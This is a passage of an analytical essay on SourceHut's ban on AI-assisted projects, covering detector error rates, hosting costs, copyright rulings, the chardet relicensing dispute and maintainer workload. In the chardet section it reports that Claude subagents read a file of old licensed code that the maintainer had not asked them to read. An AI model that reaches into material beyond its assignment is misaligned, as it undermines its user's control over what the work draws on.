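Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if most users follow the rule. Let p be the share of projects that break it, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest projects that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then:

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose SourceHut has 5,000 projects, the number it reported in 2021, and a detector classifies each one once. Nobody knows how many break the rule, so the table covers three possibilities. Its error rates are close to those of the file detector (48% caught, 1% false alarms) and the commit detector (50% caught, 6% false alarms).

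| Projects that break the rule | Detector | Correct flags | Honest projects flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (2%) | File detector | 48 | 49 | 51% |
| 100 (2%) | Commit detector | 50 | 294 | 85% |
| 500 (10%) | File detector | 240 | 45 | 16% |
| 500 (10%) | Commit detector | 250 | 270 | 52% |
| 1,500 (30%) | File detector | 720 | 35 | 5% |
| 1,500 (30%) | Commit detector | 750 | 210 | 22% |

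The fewer projects break the rule, the less SourceHut could trust a detector. The file detector's flags would usually be correct if 30% of projects broke the rule, but about half would be false if only 2% did. In every row, the detector also misses at least half of the projects that break the rule.

The table understates how many honest projects would be wrongly flagged, because a real project contains many files and each one is another chance for an error. If the file detector checked 100 files in each of 4,500 honest projects, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one file in 63% of them, or about 2,850 projects. Ignoring projects with only one or two flagged files would help, but errors are probably not independent. A programmer whose style triggers a false alarm in one file is likely to trigger more in others, and Xu and colleagues found that the false-alarm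 rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the average.

The staff would then have to investigate. If 10% of projects broke the rule, the file detector would produce 285 flags, and spending half an hour on each would take more than 140 hours at a company with perhaps two employees. Without a conclusive test, they would have to read the code, ask the maintainer about it and decide whether to believe the answer, so SourceHut would still be relying on its users' honesty.

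### False accusations

People make the same mistakes without detection software. Codeberg reports growing mistrust among contributors, with some people accused of using LLMs after they had put real effort into analysing a problem or sharing suggestions. Others tell their LLMs to hide the usual signs, which makes reviewers more suspicious of everyone. Codeberg gives no figures on how common either problem is. Like SourceHut, it does not plan to spend significant time or resources on automatic scanning.

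Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind at an open-source media player. Its maintainer rejected a contribution that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, saying it was probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence doesn't show who was right. On SourceHut, the contributor's own explanation would have been enough to establish a breach, because the rule also covers AI autocompletion.

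SourceHut promises to protect people who have used AI from harassment. The promise doesn't mention people wrongly accused of using it, although the general ban on harassment covers them too. SourceHut also hasn't said how to report a suspected violation or what evidence the staff would accept. A short statement on both would help, since a public mailing list is a bad place to make such accusations.

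### What the honour rule can achieve

The rule makes clear what kind of place SourceHut wants to be, and that alone will keep some AI-assisted projects away. Hårek's departure shows that it can influence people without being enforced. DeVault advised developers of AI-assisted projects that it would be unwise to build on a service that may suspend them if it discovers their use of AI. A programmer choosing a host for a long-term project has good reason to take this seriously, even if the chance of discovery is small.

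The rule also gives staff a clear basis for removing a project once they discover AI use. They can discover it without a detector when a developer describes the tools in a blog post, leaves an agent's signature in the commits or admits to using AI when asked. Ronacher expected Codeberg's rule to be hard to enforce, partly because he couldn't say what percentage of his own recent projects he had written himself. SourceHut's rule avoids that difficulty because it sets no minimum percentage.

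The honour system puts most of the burden on honest people, who change how they work or move elsewhere, while someone willing to lie can stay and will probably go unnoticed. SourceHut also cannot measure how many users comply, or assure people who want to avoid AI-assisted code that a particular project contains none. I expect any stricter system at a company of this size would have the same weaknesses and also lead to false accusations.

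### Since 10 September

There are no known public reports of SourceHut suspending an account, granting an exception or clarifying the rule since it took effect. On 13 November, SourceHut's home page still showed the August announcement as the latest blog post. An eleven-week gap between posts is not unusual for this blog, where DeVault and Hoffmann published nothing between 18 February and 28 May. The staff may have handled cases by private email or answered questions on a mailing list.

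## Does AI-assisted development cost a code host more?

Besides wasted CI time and oversized codebases, SourceHut complains in its August announcement that vibe-coded projects push changes often, that the load can cause outages, and that developers often abandon the projects. It also blames AI crawlers for more outages and AI for the soaring price of hardware. SourceHut published no usage figures with these claims, and it ranks these practical reasons below its political and ethical ones.

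A rule for users can reduce the costs that users create. Crawlers and hardware prices are outside their control.

### Why crawlers are so expensive

A code host's website is far larger than the code it stores because it has a separate page for each file as it stood after each commit. If a project had 1,000 files from the start and 10,000 commits, a crawler that followed every link would find 10 million file pages. But if each commit changed three files, those pages would show only about 31,000 different versions of files, and nearly all of them would be duplicates. Git stores identical versions once, and the command git clone, which downloads a whole repository, transfers them once.

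Many pages also take work to produce. A "git blame" page shows which commit last changed each line of a file, so the server has to search the file's history. Bug trackers let visitors filter tickets, for example by label. Ten labels that a visitor can switch on or off give 1,024 possible lists, and each one needs a database query. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues report that crawlers at Codeberg request these filtered lists and old copies of unchanged files, although anyone is welcome to clone the code instead.

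Heavy cloning can be expensive for a code host. Before its problems with AI crawlers, SourceHut had a dispute with Google's Go programming language team, whose package mirror was cloning terabytes of code from SourceHut every day. In the blog post where he described that dispute, DeVault also estimated that crawlers took 20% to 100% of his time in any given week. At SourceHut's late-2025 salary, that time was worth €560 to €2,800 a month, compared with a company surplus of about $2,000 a month in early 2023.

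In March 2025, SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week. DeVault checked its defences several times a day, and important projects were running weeks or months late. The usual defence is to block any internet address that requests too many pages, but the crawlers' requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections. No address made more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. The crawlers also posed as ordinary browsers, so SourceHut sometimes blocked real users by mistake.

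Anubis, which SourceHut had installed on parts of its site by April 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before showing the page. One reader barely notices the delay, but a crawler that uses tens of thousands of addresses has to solve the puzzle repeatedly. The puzzle normally requires JavaScript, which some people turn off, so DeVault was also looking at go-away, a similar tool that can work without it. Codeberg's defences have also limited or blocked some legitimate users.

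DeVault has not published a newer estimate of the time he spends on crawlers. In their May 2026 update, DeVault and Hoffmann describe denial-of-service attacks and spam accounts at length, but they don't mention crawlers or link the attacks to AI companies. The August announcement still lists crawlers as a cause of outages. The problem evidently continues, but it may be smaller than in early 2025.

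### The price of a drive

Codeberg, which owns its servers, says the training and use of LLMs have drastically raised the price of solid-state drives and memory. It cites one type of drive that it bought for €700 "only some years ago" and that now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock.

One drive is a small sample, and Codeberg doesn't give the year of the earlier purchase. But the example shows why a small host might worry more about wasted storage than it used to. Storing the same abandoned project on a new drive of that type now costs more than five times as much. Turning away AI-assisted projects may let a host wait longer before buying another drive.

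### What coding agents do to a host

Codeberg also provides the most direct evidence about AI-assisted projects on a small host. It reports that some projects with one developer and almost no users consume at least as many resources as some of its largest community projects. They run heavy automated tests and often publish large files for download, and Codeberg says some seem to support more platforms than they have users.

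A programmer who wanted to test a program on six operating systems once had to write and debug a configuration for each, and might have settled for two. With a coding agent, the programmer can request all six in one sentence, and the host then pays for six builds after every push.

Codeberg gives no numbers, however, and its staff are more likely to notice an AI-assisted project that fills a disk than a 200-line script written with the same tool. Its account shows that some vibe-coded projects are very expensive to host, but not that most are. It offers little evidence about experienced programmers who accept an occasional suggestion from an autocomplete tool, even though SourceHut's rule covers them too.

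An abandoned project probably costs the host much less than an active one, because it usually stops using CI once the developer stops pushing changes. It still takes up disk space, and crawlers still visit it. SourceHut's complaint is mainly that the earlier spending achieved nothing, but that is also true of many hobby projects that people write by hand.

Much larger organisations have published figures on coding agents. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, reported that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks like a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 a day is nearly seven times the May average.

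Merging changes is a small part of the work. Anthropic's CI system fetches the code about 25 million times a day, or roughly 800 to 1,500 times per merged change, depending on which September figure one uses. Few SourceHut projects could resemble this, because Anthropic keeps an enormous codebase in one repository and tests it very heavily. But the example shows that a modest number of changes can create a lot of work for servers.

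GitHub's figures cover a whole public code host. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports the following growth over about a year:

| Monthly activity on GitHub | Autumn 2025 | Late summer or autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 0.69 billion | 3.35 billion | 4.9 times |
| CI runs (GitHub Actions) | About 0.8 billion | 3.26 billion | 4 times |
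| All Git activity | 218.2 billion events | 473.3 billion events | 2.2 times |

GitHub attributes the surge to coding agents. According to Brian Celenza, one of its engineers, an agent working in a loop saves its work "after nearly every action", whereas a human programmer usually commits a finished change. Commits stay on the programmer's computer and add no load to the host until the agent pushes them. Each push can then start a new round of tests.

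The table partly supports SourceHut's complaint. Pushes became much more frequent, but CI runs grew slightly less than pushes, so the average push started no more runs than a year earlier. If AI-assisted projects have wastefully complex CI, the waste must come from longer runs, which these figures don't measure. The totals also include new users and new projects, so they don't show how much more an AI-assisted project costs than a comparable one written by hand.

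Growth on this scale causes outages. GitHub was down for almost eight hours on 17 August 2026, after traffic reached a new peak and an important component failed to keep up. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* describes this outage and another that month as capacity failures. By then, the company had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began preparing for ten times its existing capacity in October 2025, but had decided by February that it needed thirty times.

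Adding hardware was not enough because of how GitHub stores code. It keeps five full copies of each repository by default, and every copy takes part in every push, so a push is only as fast as the slowest copy. Extra copies help GitHub serve more reads but make pushes slower, and coding agents increase both kinds of traffic at once. In GitHub's new design, the servers only have to agree when a branch moves to a new commit and can do most other work independently.

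*Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presents the design as a way for thousands of agents to push to one repository at once. In internal tests, a single repository accepted 7,200 pushes a second from 5,000 agents, according to *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026). Only a limited group has access so far, and GitHub plans a wider release in early 2027.

Better engineering can also greatly reduce the computing resources needed to handle each change. Nesbitt reports that Anthropic replaced git with its own system, which Anthropic says needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the git servers did. Seven people built it, and the move took five months. That is about 35 months of work for one person, or nearly a year and a half for a staff of two doing nothing else. SourceHut doesn't need a system that large, but it can't respond to rising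 traffic the way GitHub and Anthropic have.

### What would a ban save?

Crawlers are SourceHut's best-documented cost, and the new rule does very little to reduce it. They were overwhelming the site in early 2025, well before SourceHut restricted its users' tools. They collect public code and discussions, and will presumably continue as long as SourceHut hosts any. A host that promises human-written code might even become more attractive to companies that want training data, though there is no evidence of this yet.

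AI-assisted development can raise a code host's costs in one indirect way, by giving crawlers more pages to fetch. The number of file pages depends on the number of files multiplied by the number of commits, so if vibe coding doubles both, a project has four times as many pages. Keeping such projects out makes the site smaller and somewhat cheaper to defend. But SourceHut still welcomes mirrors of the Linux kernel, and one of those probably gives crawlers more to fetch than a great many small AI-assisted projects combined.

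The saving would have to come mainly from CI and storage, and its size depends on facts SourceHut has not published. It could be large if a few agent-run projects use most of the build time, but the rule will save almost nothing if the heaviest users are compilers and operating systems that people wrote by hand. SourceHut could find out by listing its 20 heaviest CI users and asking how many use AI, without naming anyone in public.

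The honour system limits the saving further, because someone who runs agents all night can stay by not mentioning it, and a user who is honest and leaves, as Hårek did, may have cost SourceHut very little.

### Limiting use directly

A host can also restrict heavy use without asking how anyone wrote their code. Ronacher argued that if Codeberg's objection is to spam and excessive use of resources, its rules should address those. A host could give each project a monthly allowance of build time, cap the size of repositories, or cancel a build when a newer push makes it obsolete.

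If an agent pushes 50 times a day and each push starts a ten-minute build, it uses 15,000 build minutes in a 30-day month. A person who pushes three times a day on 20 working days, starting the same build each time, uses 600. With a monthly allowance of 3,000 minutes, the host could stop or charge the first project without affecting the second. The allowance would also limit a wasteful project written by a human, but not a programmer who uses AI and rarely runs a build.

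In about 2021, SourceHut began to require payment for CI because people were using its computers to mine cryptocurrency. That requirement is less useful against vibe coding because the subscription price doesn't depend on usage. A cryptocurrency miner needs the computing time to be worth more than the fee, but a developer who wants an agent to build an app may pay €4 a month and use hundreds of euros' worth of builds. SourceHut would have to charge by usage to deter that developer.

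Metering would conflict with SourceHut's practice of letting users choose their own price. A student who maintains an operating system may need hours of testing every day and be unable to pay for it. Under a strict allowance, that student would have to ask for an exemption, and the staff would have to decide whether the project deserved one. They couldn't decide from usage alone, because a valuable project may use as much testing as one that its only developer will soon abandon.

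Metering also takes time to build and run. Someone has to write the software that counts minutes, send warnings, correct mistaken bills and answer people who think their limit is unfair. Some users would try to get around it, such as by splitting a project across several accounts. DeVault recalls alternating between building defences against cryptocurrency miners and near-complete outages when the miners defeated them. More recently, Hoffmann stopped spam accounts by blocking the email services they came from. When the spammers moved to Gmail, which SourceHut can hardly block, he had to write a keyword filter instead.

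The best practical argument for SourceHut's decision is that, for a company with perhaps two employees, adding a sentence to the terms of service is much cheaper than building a billing system, and the rule can take effect before usage grows. GitHub's pushes grew almost fivefold in a year. With similar growth, a host with a small surplus could be in serious trouble before it had enough data to prove that agents were responsible.

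But the ban also takes staff time, because SourceHut has promised to judge each case individually and help projects move. An automatic limit needs less judgment in ordinary cases, because it depends only on whether a project has used 3,000 minutes. The staff could also start with something simpler than metered billing, such as a generous cap that affects only the few heaviest projects and an email address for anyone who needs more. They would then have to talk to perhaps a dozen maintainers, and wouldn't need to know whether any of them had used an LLM.

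Such a cap would deal with most of the waste that SourceHut describes, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Codeberg already considers resource use under its informal guidelines, and is likely to tolerate small experiments but discourage projects that use far more resources than anything the people involved could have created by hand. SourceHut's practical reasons are a better argument for a cap than for a ban on a single AI-written function or email.

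## Do language models harm or help free software?

A cap on build time would not answer SourceHut's larger complaint, which is that LLMs take from open source and give little in return. In the August announcement, SourceHut bases this argument on its mission statement, which begins "We are here to make free software better" and promises not to exploit users. The argument runs roughly as follows:

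1. AI companies train LLMs on vast amounts of open-source code and disregard its licences and its authors' wishes.
2. The resulting models are proprietary, and the companies charge rent for code that reworks their training data.
3. The companies give little back to open source.
4. The relationship therefore seems to exploit the people SourceHut is responsible for.

The claim about training is partly legal and partly moral, and either part could be right without the other. The claim about rent fits the leading commercial models better than open-weight ones. The claim that free software gets little in return is hard to reconcile with SourceHut's concession, in the same announcement, that LLMs find real bugs and that open-source software has become more robust as a result.

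### What the licences require

Copyright covers the code a programmer writes, and an open-source licence gives everyone else permission to use it on certain conditions. One of the most common is attribution. A US appeals court explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) that this means a copy of the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice, must accompany any copy or derivative of the code. The MIT licence requires little more. Copyleft licences such as the GPL add a duty to pass on the same freedoms. The LGPL, a weaker copyleft licence for libraries, lets closed programs use a library but requires modified versions of the library itself to stay under the LGPL.

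Most of these conditions apply only when someone distributes the code. A company can download a GPL program, change it and run it on its own computers without publishing anything. The conditions also cover only copies and derivative works, which are new works that contain protected parts of an old one. Copyright protects the way a programmer expressed an idea, but not the idea, so someone can learn a technique from a GPL program and write their own version without any obligation to the original author.

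An AI company that trains a model in its own data centre is not obviously breaking an open-source licence. A breach is easier to show when the model gives a user a recognisable piece of someone's program without the notice its licence requires, and the user publishes it. The user may not know the code was copied, because nothing in the output shows where it came from.

One could also argue that a model is a derivative of all the code in its training data. This would be awkward for free software, because most copyleft conditions apply only to those who distribute a work. They would bind the developers of open-weight models but not companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it.

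### What the courts have decided

The lawsuit closest to SourceHut's complaint is over Copilot and Codex, another AI coding tool. Programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub brought it against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the licence or their names. They relied mainly on a section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that prohibits removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work.

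District judge Jon Tigar dismissed that claim in 2024. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), he held that the section applied only to identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any. On 16 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The judges wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notice and so doesn't remove one. They refused to consider whether the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument.

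The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called it a win for programmers because it stopped lawyers from turning a narrow provision into a new source of liability. But the court did not decide whether Copilot breaches open-source licences. Two claims for breach of contract remain, and they are closer to SourceHut's point than the DMCA claim was. None of the remaining claims is for ordinary copyright infringement, so the courts may never decide in this case whether training on open-source code is lawful.

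Other American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta over training on books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended heavily on the facts in each case's record. The judge in Anthropic's case considered the training separately from the company's library of pirated books.

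The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, however, sided with the copyright holder. On 29 September 2026 it upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* explains that Ross had built an AI search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a case. The judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

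Rightsholders nevertheless expect the ruling to help them. Madigan (2026) titled his analysis for the Copyright Alliance *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges' treatment of merger, the principle that copyright doesn't protect a text if there are only a few ways to express its idea. Merger matters for software because a court that applied it narrowly could let one programmer own the only sensible way to write a small fix.

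A larger decision is pending in Manhattan, where the parties to the combined lawsuits against OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

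SourceHut is a Dutch company, and the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets people copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. SourceHut's ban on training crawlers looks like such a reservation. But SourceHut doesn't own its users' code, so it may not be able to reserve that right for them.

None of these rulings establishes how often a model copies licensed code. The examples in the GitHub lawsuit show that it can happen, but a few examples selected for a complaint are weak evidence of the rate. Even a low rate could matter in a large project. If one in 1,000 accepted suggestions contained a recognisable piece of someone's program, a project that accepted 5,000 suggestions would contain about five, and its maintainers wouldn't know where they were.

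### Is it unfair even if it is legal?

SourceHut's complaint could be right even if every court sides with the AI companies. A programmer who releases code under the GPL lets other people build on the work in exchange for sharing what they build. An AI company that trains on the code benefits from the work but may share nothing in return. It may still have met every condition of the licence, because the people who wrote it were thinking about copies and modified versions, not training.

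The complaint is weaker on behalf of authors who chose the MIT licence, because they agreed to let companies sell their code in closed products and asked only for credit. They may reasonably mind losing the credit, but they have less reason to object to someone making money. Some authors in both groups also use LLMs every day and presumably don't feel exploited by them.

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models "learn" from works instead of reproducing them. Programmers also learn from other people's code, and open source has always encouraged it. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but students sometimes become contributors, and a student who learns from a GPL program can't then write code for millions of paying customers at once. A fair use ruling won't settle whether this difference in scale makes training models on free software exploitative, because that is a moral question.

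### The chardet rewrite

SourceHut gave one specific example of harm, the use of an LLM to rewrite chardet and escape its copyleft licence. Chardet is a Python library that detects a text's character encoding so that a program can display the right letters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating C++ code from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and it inherited that code's copyleft licence, the LGPL. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. It has more than 130 million downloads a month.

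Blanchard had wanted to change the licence for years. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, the set of modules that comes with Python, but its LGPL licence ruled it out. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard writing in 2021 that there was no real way to relicense the code. Claude later wrote version 7.0.0 in five days to Blanchard's specifications, and he released it under the MIT licence on 2 March 2026.

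Pilgrim had withdrawn from the internet in 2011. Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* recounts that Pilgrim reappeared two days after the release and opened a ticket entitled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that anyone who modifies LGPL code must keep it under the LGPL. In his view, the maintainers could not call their version a complete rewrite, because they had seen so much of the original, and adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

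Pilgrim was comparing the project with a clean-room reimplementation, in which one team studies a program and writes down what it does. A second team, which has never seen the program, writes a new one from that description. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the built-in software of the IBM PC. If the programs are similar, the second team can show that it had nothing to copy from.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard concedes that his process only approximated this. He wrote the specifications after more than a decade of working on the old code, and Claude's training data included chardet. When he asked Claude to describe the library from memory, it explained most of the design in detail, but it got a formula wrong, left out several components and invented names for others.

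Claude also read old files during the project. Blanchard first told Pilgrim that he had started with "no access to the old source tree", but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude had opened some of the old code. Blanchard later published the full transcripts. On the first day, he stopped Claude from listing the old repository, then told it to consult three files that he says he wrote almost entirely himself. The most serious exposure came two days after Claude finished the detection engine, when subagents (extra copies of the model that handle part of a task) read a 567-line file of old code in full to check how some options behaved. Blanchard had not asked them to read it.

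Git attributes 510 of those lines to Blanchard, but that count may overstate Blanchard's authorship because git credits each line to the last person who changed it. When someone edits another author's line, part of the expression may still belong to the earlier author.

Blanchard's main defence is that the finished code doesn't resemble the old code. He compared successive versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names:

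| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

The average similarity alone would be poor evidence. Blanchard agrees that version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code and was still under the LGPL, but he had added so much other material that its average similarity to 5.2.0 was only 3.3%. Its maximum similarity, 80%, gave a better picture. For version 7.0.0, even the maximum was only 1.3%. JPlag found three short matches, which were import statements, routine command-line code and a false match between two lists of values. Git found no surviving lines by Pilgrim in version 7.0.0, compared with 1,207 in 6.0.0.

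Corbet explains why low similarity may not settle whether one program derives from another. If an LLM translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a detector would find little in common, but most people would agree that the new version derived from the old one. American courts therefore look at a program's structure as well as its text. Under a test from a 1992 case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, they first set aside whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the problem requires, and then compare what is left.

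Blanchard argues that the new chardet keeps nothing from the old one that copyright protects. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel and picked the result with the highest confidence score. The new one sends the text through 12 stages, each of which either gives an answer or narrows the list of possible encodings. Several other encoding detectors work in much the same way, including one that a developer wrote from scratch for Firefox.

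Some prominent people in open source agree with Blanchard about the law. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL and saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0.0 had to use that licence. Fontana noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. Blanchard also cites Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition. Perens advised against rejecting AI-written programs over legal risk if tests had confirmed that they were not very similar to other works. No court has ruled on a rewrite of this kind.

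The new version is still in use. Blanchard has since replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require credit, and chardet's documentation now lists version 7.0.0 under it. He made the change to avoid the question of whether anyone can own AI-written code. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (tuananh, 2026) also raises this question, which matters much more for copyleft projects because they may be weakening their own licences by accepting such code. A licence can impose conditions only on code that somebody owns, so if nobody owns Claude's output, a company could take the AI-written parts of a GPL program and make them proprietary.

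Blanchard could also have avoided much of the trouble by giving the rewrite a new name. He kept the name chardet, so people who updated received new code and a new licence together. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* calls keeping the name the real mistake, and Corbet agrees that a new one would have caused much less controversy. Blanchard replied that most users would then have stayed on the slower version. But his choice passed the legal uncertainty on to people who had no say in it. Feldroy (2026), in *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, found the rewrite promising but had to think carefully about the dispute before updating a package that depended on chardet.

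### Can copyleft survive cheap rewriting?

If courts accept rewrites like Blanchard's, a company that dislikes a copyleft licence could have an LLM write a replacement for a library under that licence. Blanchard calls this concern legitimate, but points out that reimplementation is not new and that the GNU project, which helped start the free software movement, reimplemented Unix. Such work used to take a team of engineers months. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* argues that AI now makes it possible to put any open-source code under any licence, or none.

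Free software could benefit too, because volunteers could use the same tools to replace closed programs. Corbet observes that copyleft's real goal may, ironically, have been the end of copyright. But volunteers would usually have to work from a closed program's behaviour and manual, whereas an LLM can study an open-source program's code.

Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer Macs, has already changed its licence in response to what Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) calls "LLM-assisted license laundering". A Russian-language article, *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (hobbit, 2026), reports that the makers of some commercial clones copied unfinished code from developers' personal repositories. They also published derived work without credit, or used AI tools to rewrite the code and hide its origin.

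The GPL should help Asahi against companies that copy its code into closed products. It may do little against rewriting. The clone makers already ignored the MIT licence's requirement to give credit. If a rewrite is too different to count as a derivative work, the GPL doesn't apply to it either.

### Maintainers' time

SourceHut also reports that many maintainers complain of exhaustion from a "deluge" of low-quality AI-generated contributions. Codeberg likewise says that people, often with good intentions, submit LLM-generated changes that take little effort to make but a long time to review. Neither organisation gives figures, so it is hard to say how widespread the problem is or how much time it takes.

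AI tools could bring a project more useful contributions and still leave it accepting fewer of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a maintainer can review 20 contributions a week, receives exactly 20, and finds 12 worth accepting. AI tools then bring in another 60, of which 12 are good. There are now twice as many good contributions, but they make up only 30% of the total. If the maintainer still reviews 20 a week and can't tell in advance which are good, about six will be worth accepting.

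Andreas Kling, who leads development of Ladybird, a new web browser, wrote that a substantial patch used to imply substantial effort, and that this effort was a fair sign of good faith. He no longer thinks so. In June 2026, he announced that Ladybird would stop accepting public pull requests (Willison, 2026).

Kling wanted the people who introduce a change to decide that it belongs in the browser and answer for the consequences. He was not trying to keep AI-written code out, and wrote that whether someone typed the code by hand was "beside the point". Ladybird later published its first alpha release in November, so the decision evidently didn't stop its development. But strangers can no longer work their way into the project by sending in small fixes, which is how many people start in open source.

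Codeberg's wider fear is that programmers will stop working together. Someone who needs a small tool can now have an LLM write one from scratch instead of improving an existing project, and nobody maintains the result. Shared projects then attract fewer contributors, which makes collaboration less rewarding and encourages more people to work alone. This is plausible, but Codeberg doesn't show that it is happening on a large scale. Some people who generate their own tools would previously have gone without, so no shared project has lost their help.

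### Bugs that models find

LLMs can also save maintainers from serious trouble by finding bugs, including security holes. SourceHut acknowledges this but doesn't say how many holes LLMs have found or how serious they were. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who rejects most AI-assisted patches to drivers/staging, has found real kernel bugs with an AI-assisted testing tool.

Attackers can use similar models to look for flaws, so a project that refuses to use them may learn about its own bugs after attackers do. This is a good reason for SourceHut to allow private security analysis. Its requirement that people write the fix themselves could delay it by hours in an emergency. But a maintainer who writes the fix has to understand the bug, and is less likely to publish a patch that only partly fixes it.

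Good bug reports also add to the workload. If an audit finds 20 real flaws in a volunteer project, the volunteers have 20 fixes to write and test, probably sooner than they had planned. Users are much safer afterwards, but the maintainers may be as exhausted as those who spent a month rejecting bad contributions.

### Faster and better code

Chardet, SourceHut's example of harm, is also a good example of what an expert can do with an LLM. Blanchard maintains the library in his spare time and estimated that a rewrite by hand would have taken months at best. The new version is about 41 times faster than the old one. It has about 4,000 lines of Python, whereas version 6.0.0 had about 10,600 plus 282,800 program-generated lines.

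The gain in accuracy is less clear. Blanchard reports a score of 88% for version 6.0.0. The documentation reports 96.8% for version 7.0.0 on 2,179 test files, but puts the improvement over 6.0.0 at only 2.3 percentage points, which implies that the older version scored about 94.5% on those files. Accuracy did improve, but probably by less than the 8.8 points between the two reported scores. The test files also came from Blanchard's own project.

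Blanchard says that some of the rewrite's code for compatibility with older versions contained bugs that took weeks to fix. He had unusual advantages, including long experience with the problem, a large collection of tests and older versions to compare against. A beginner who asked for an encoding detector would have had much more trouble telling whether the result was any good. Chardet shows that AI-assisted work can be excellent, but one project led by an expert can't show how good such work usually is.

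### Open-weight models as a reply

SourceHut objects to paying rent for proprietary models, but open-weight models have made this easier to avoid. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. As of September, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index of capability and cost 60% as much. On FrontierSWE, a test based on real software-engineering tasks, the open-weight K3 scored 81.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 86.6.

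For a free software project, a small difference in capability may matter less than control. A maintainer who runs a model on their own computer avoids fees and can keep unpublished code private. But the models that run on modest equipment are weaker. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the leading model, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other challenge.

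Most open-weight models are still not "open" in the sense free software developers mean. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without it, nobody outside the company can find out whose code the model was trained on or rebuild the model from scratch. Releasing the weights also doesn't give credit to programmers who wanted it for their code.

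A few projects go further, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Outsiders can inspect such a model's training data, and programmers whose work is in it can use and improve the model for free. That answers much of SourceHut's complaint about exploitation, although a GPL author could still object if the model was trained on their code and released on terms that allow proprietary versions.

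Most developers who choose an open-weight model will probably use one from a commercial company, because those are currently the strongest. They can keep the version they have downloaded, but they depend on the company to release the next one.

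## Do the climate, labour and health arguments hold up?

SourceHut calls the climate its biggest concern about AI, and even a model that anyone could download and inspect would need electricity. In its August announcement, SourceHut says planned AI infrastructure is expected to need about as much electricity as India, the one figure it gives for the size of the problem. It argues that this demand uses up clean power or leads to new fossil-fuel plants, and that ordinary customers often pay for it. It also raises concerns about jobs, the pay of people who help train models, the loss of skill, and users whom chatbots have, in its words, "talked into psychosis or suicide".

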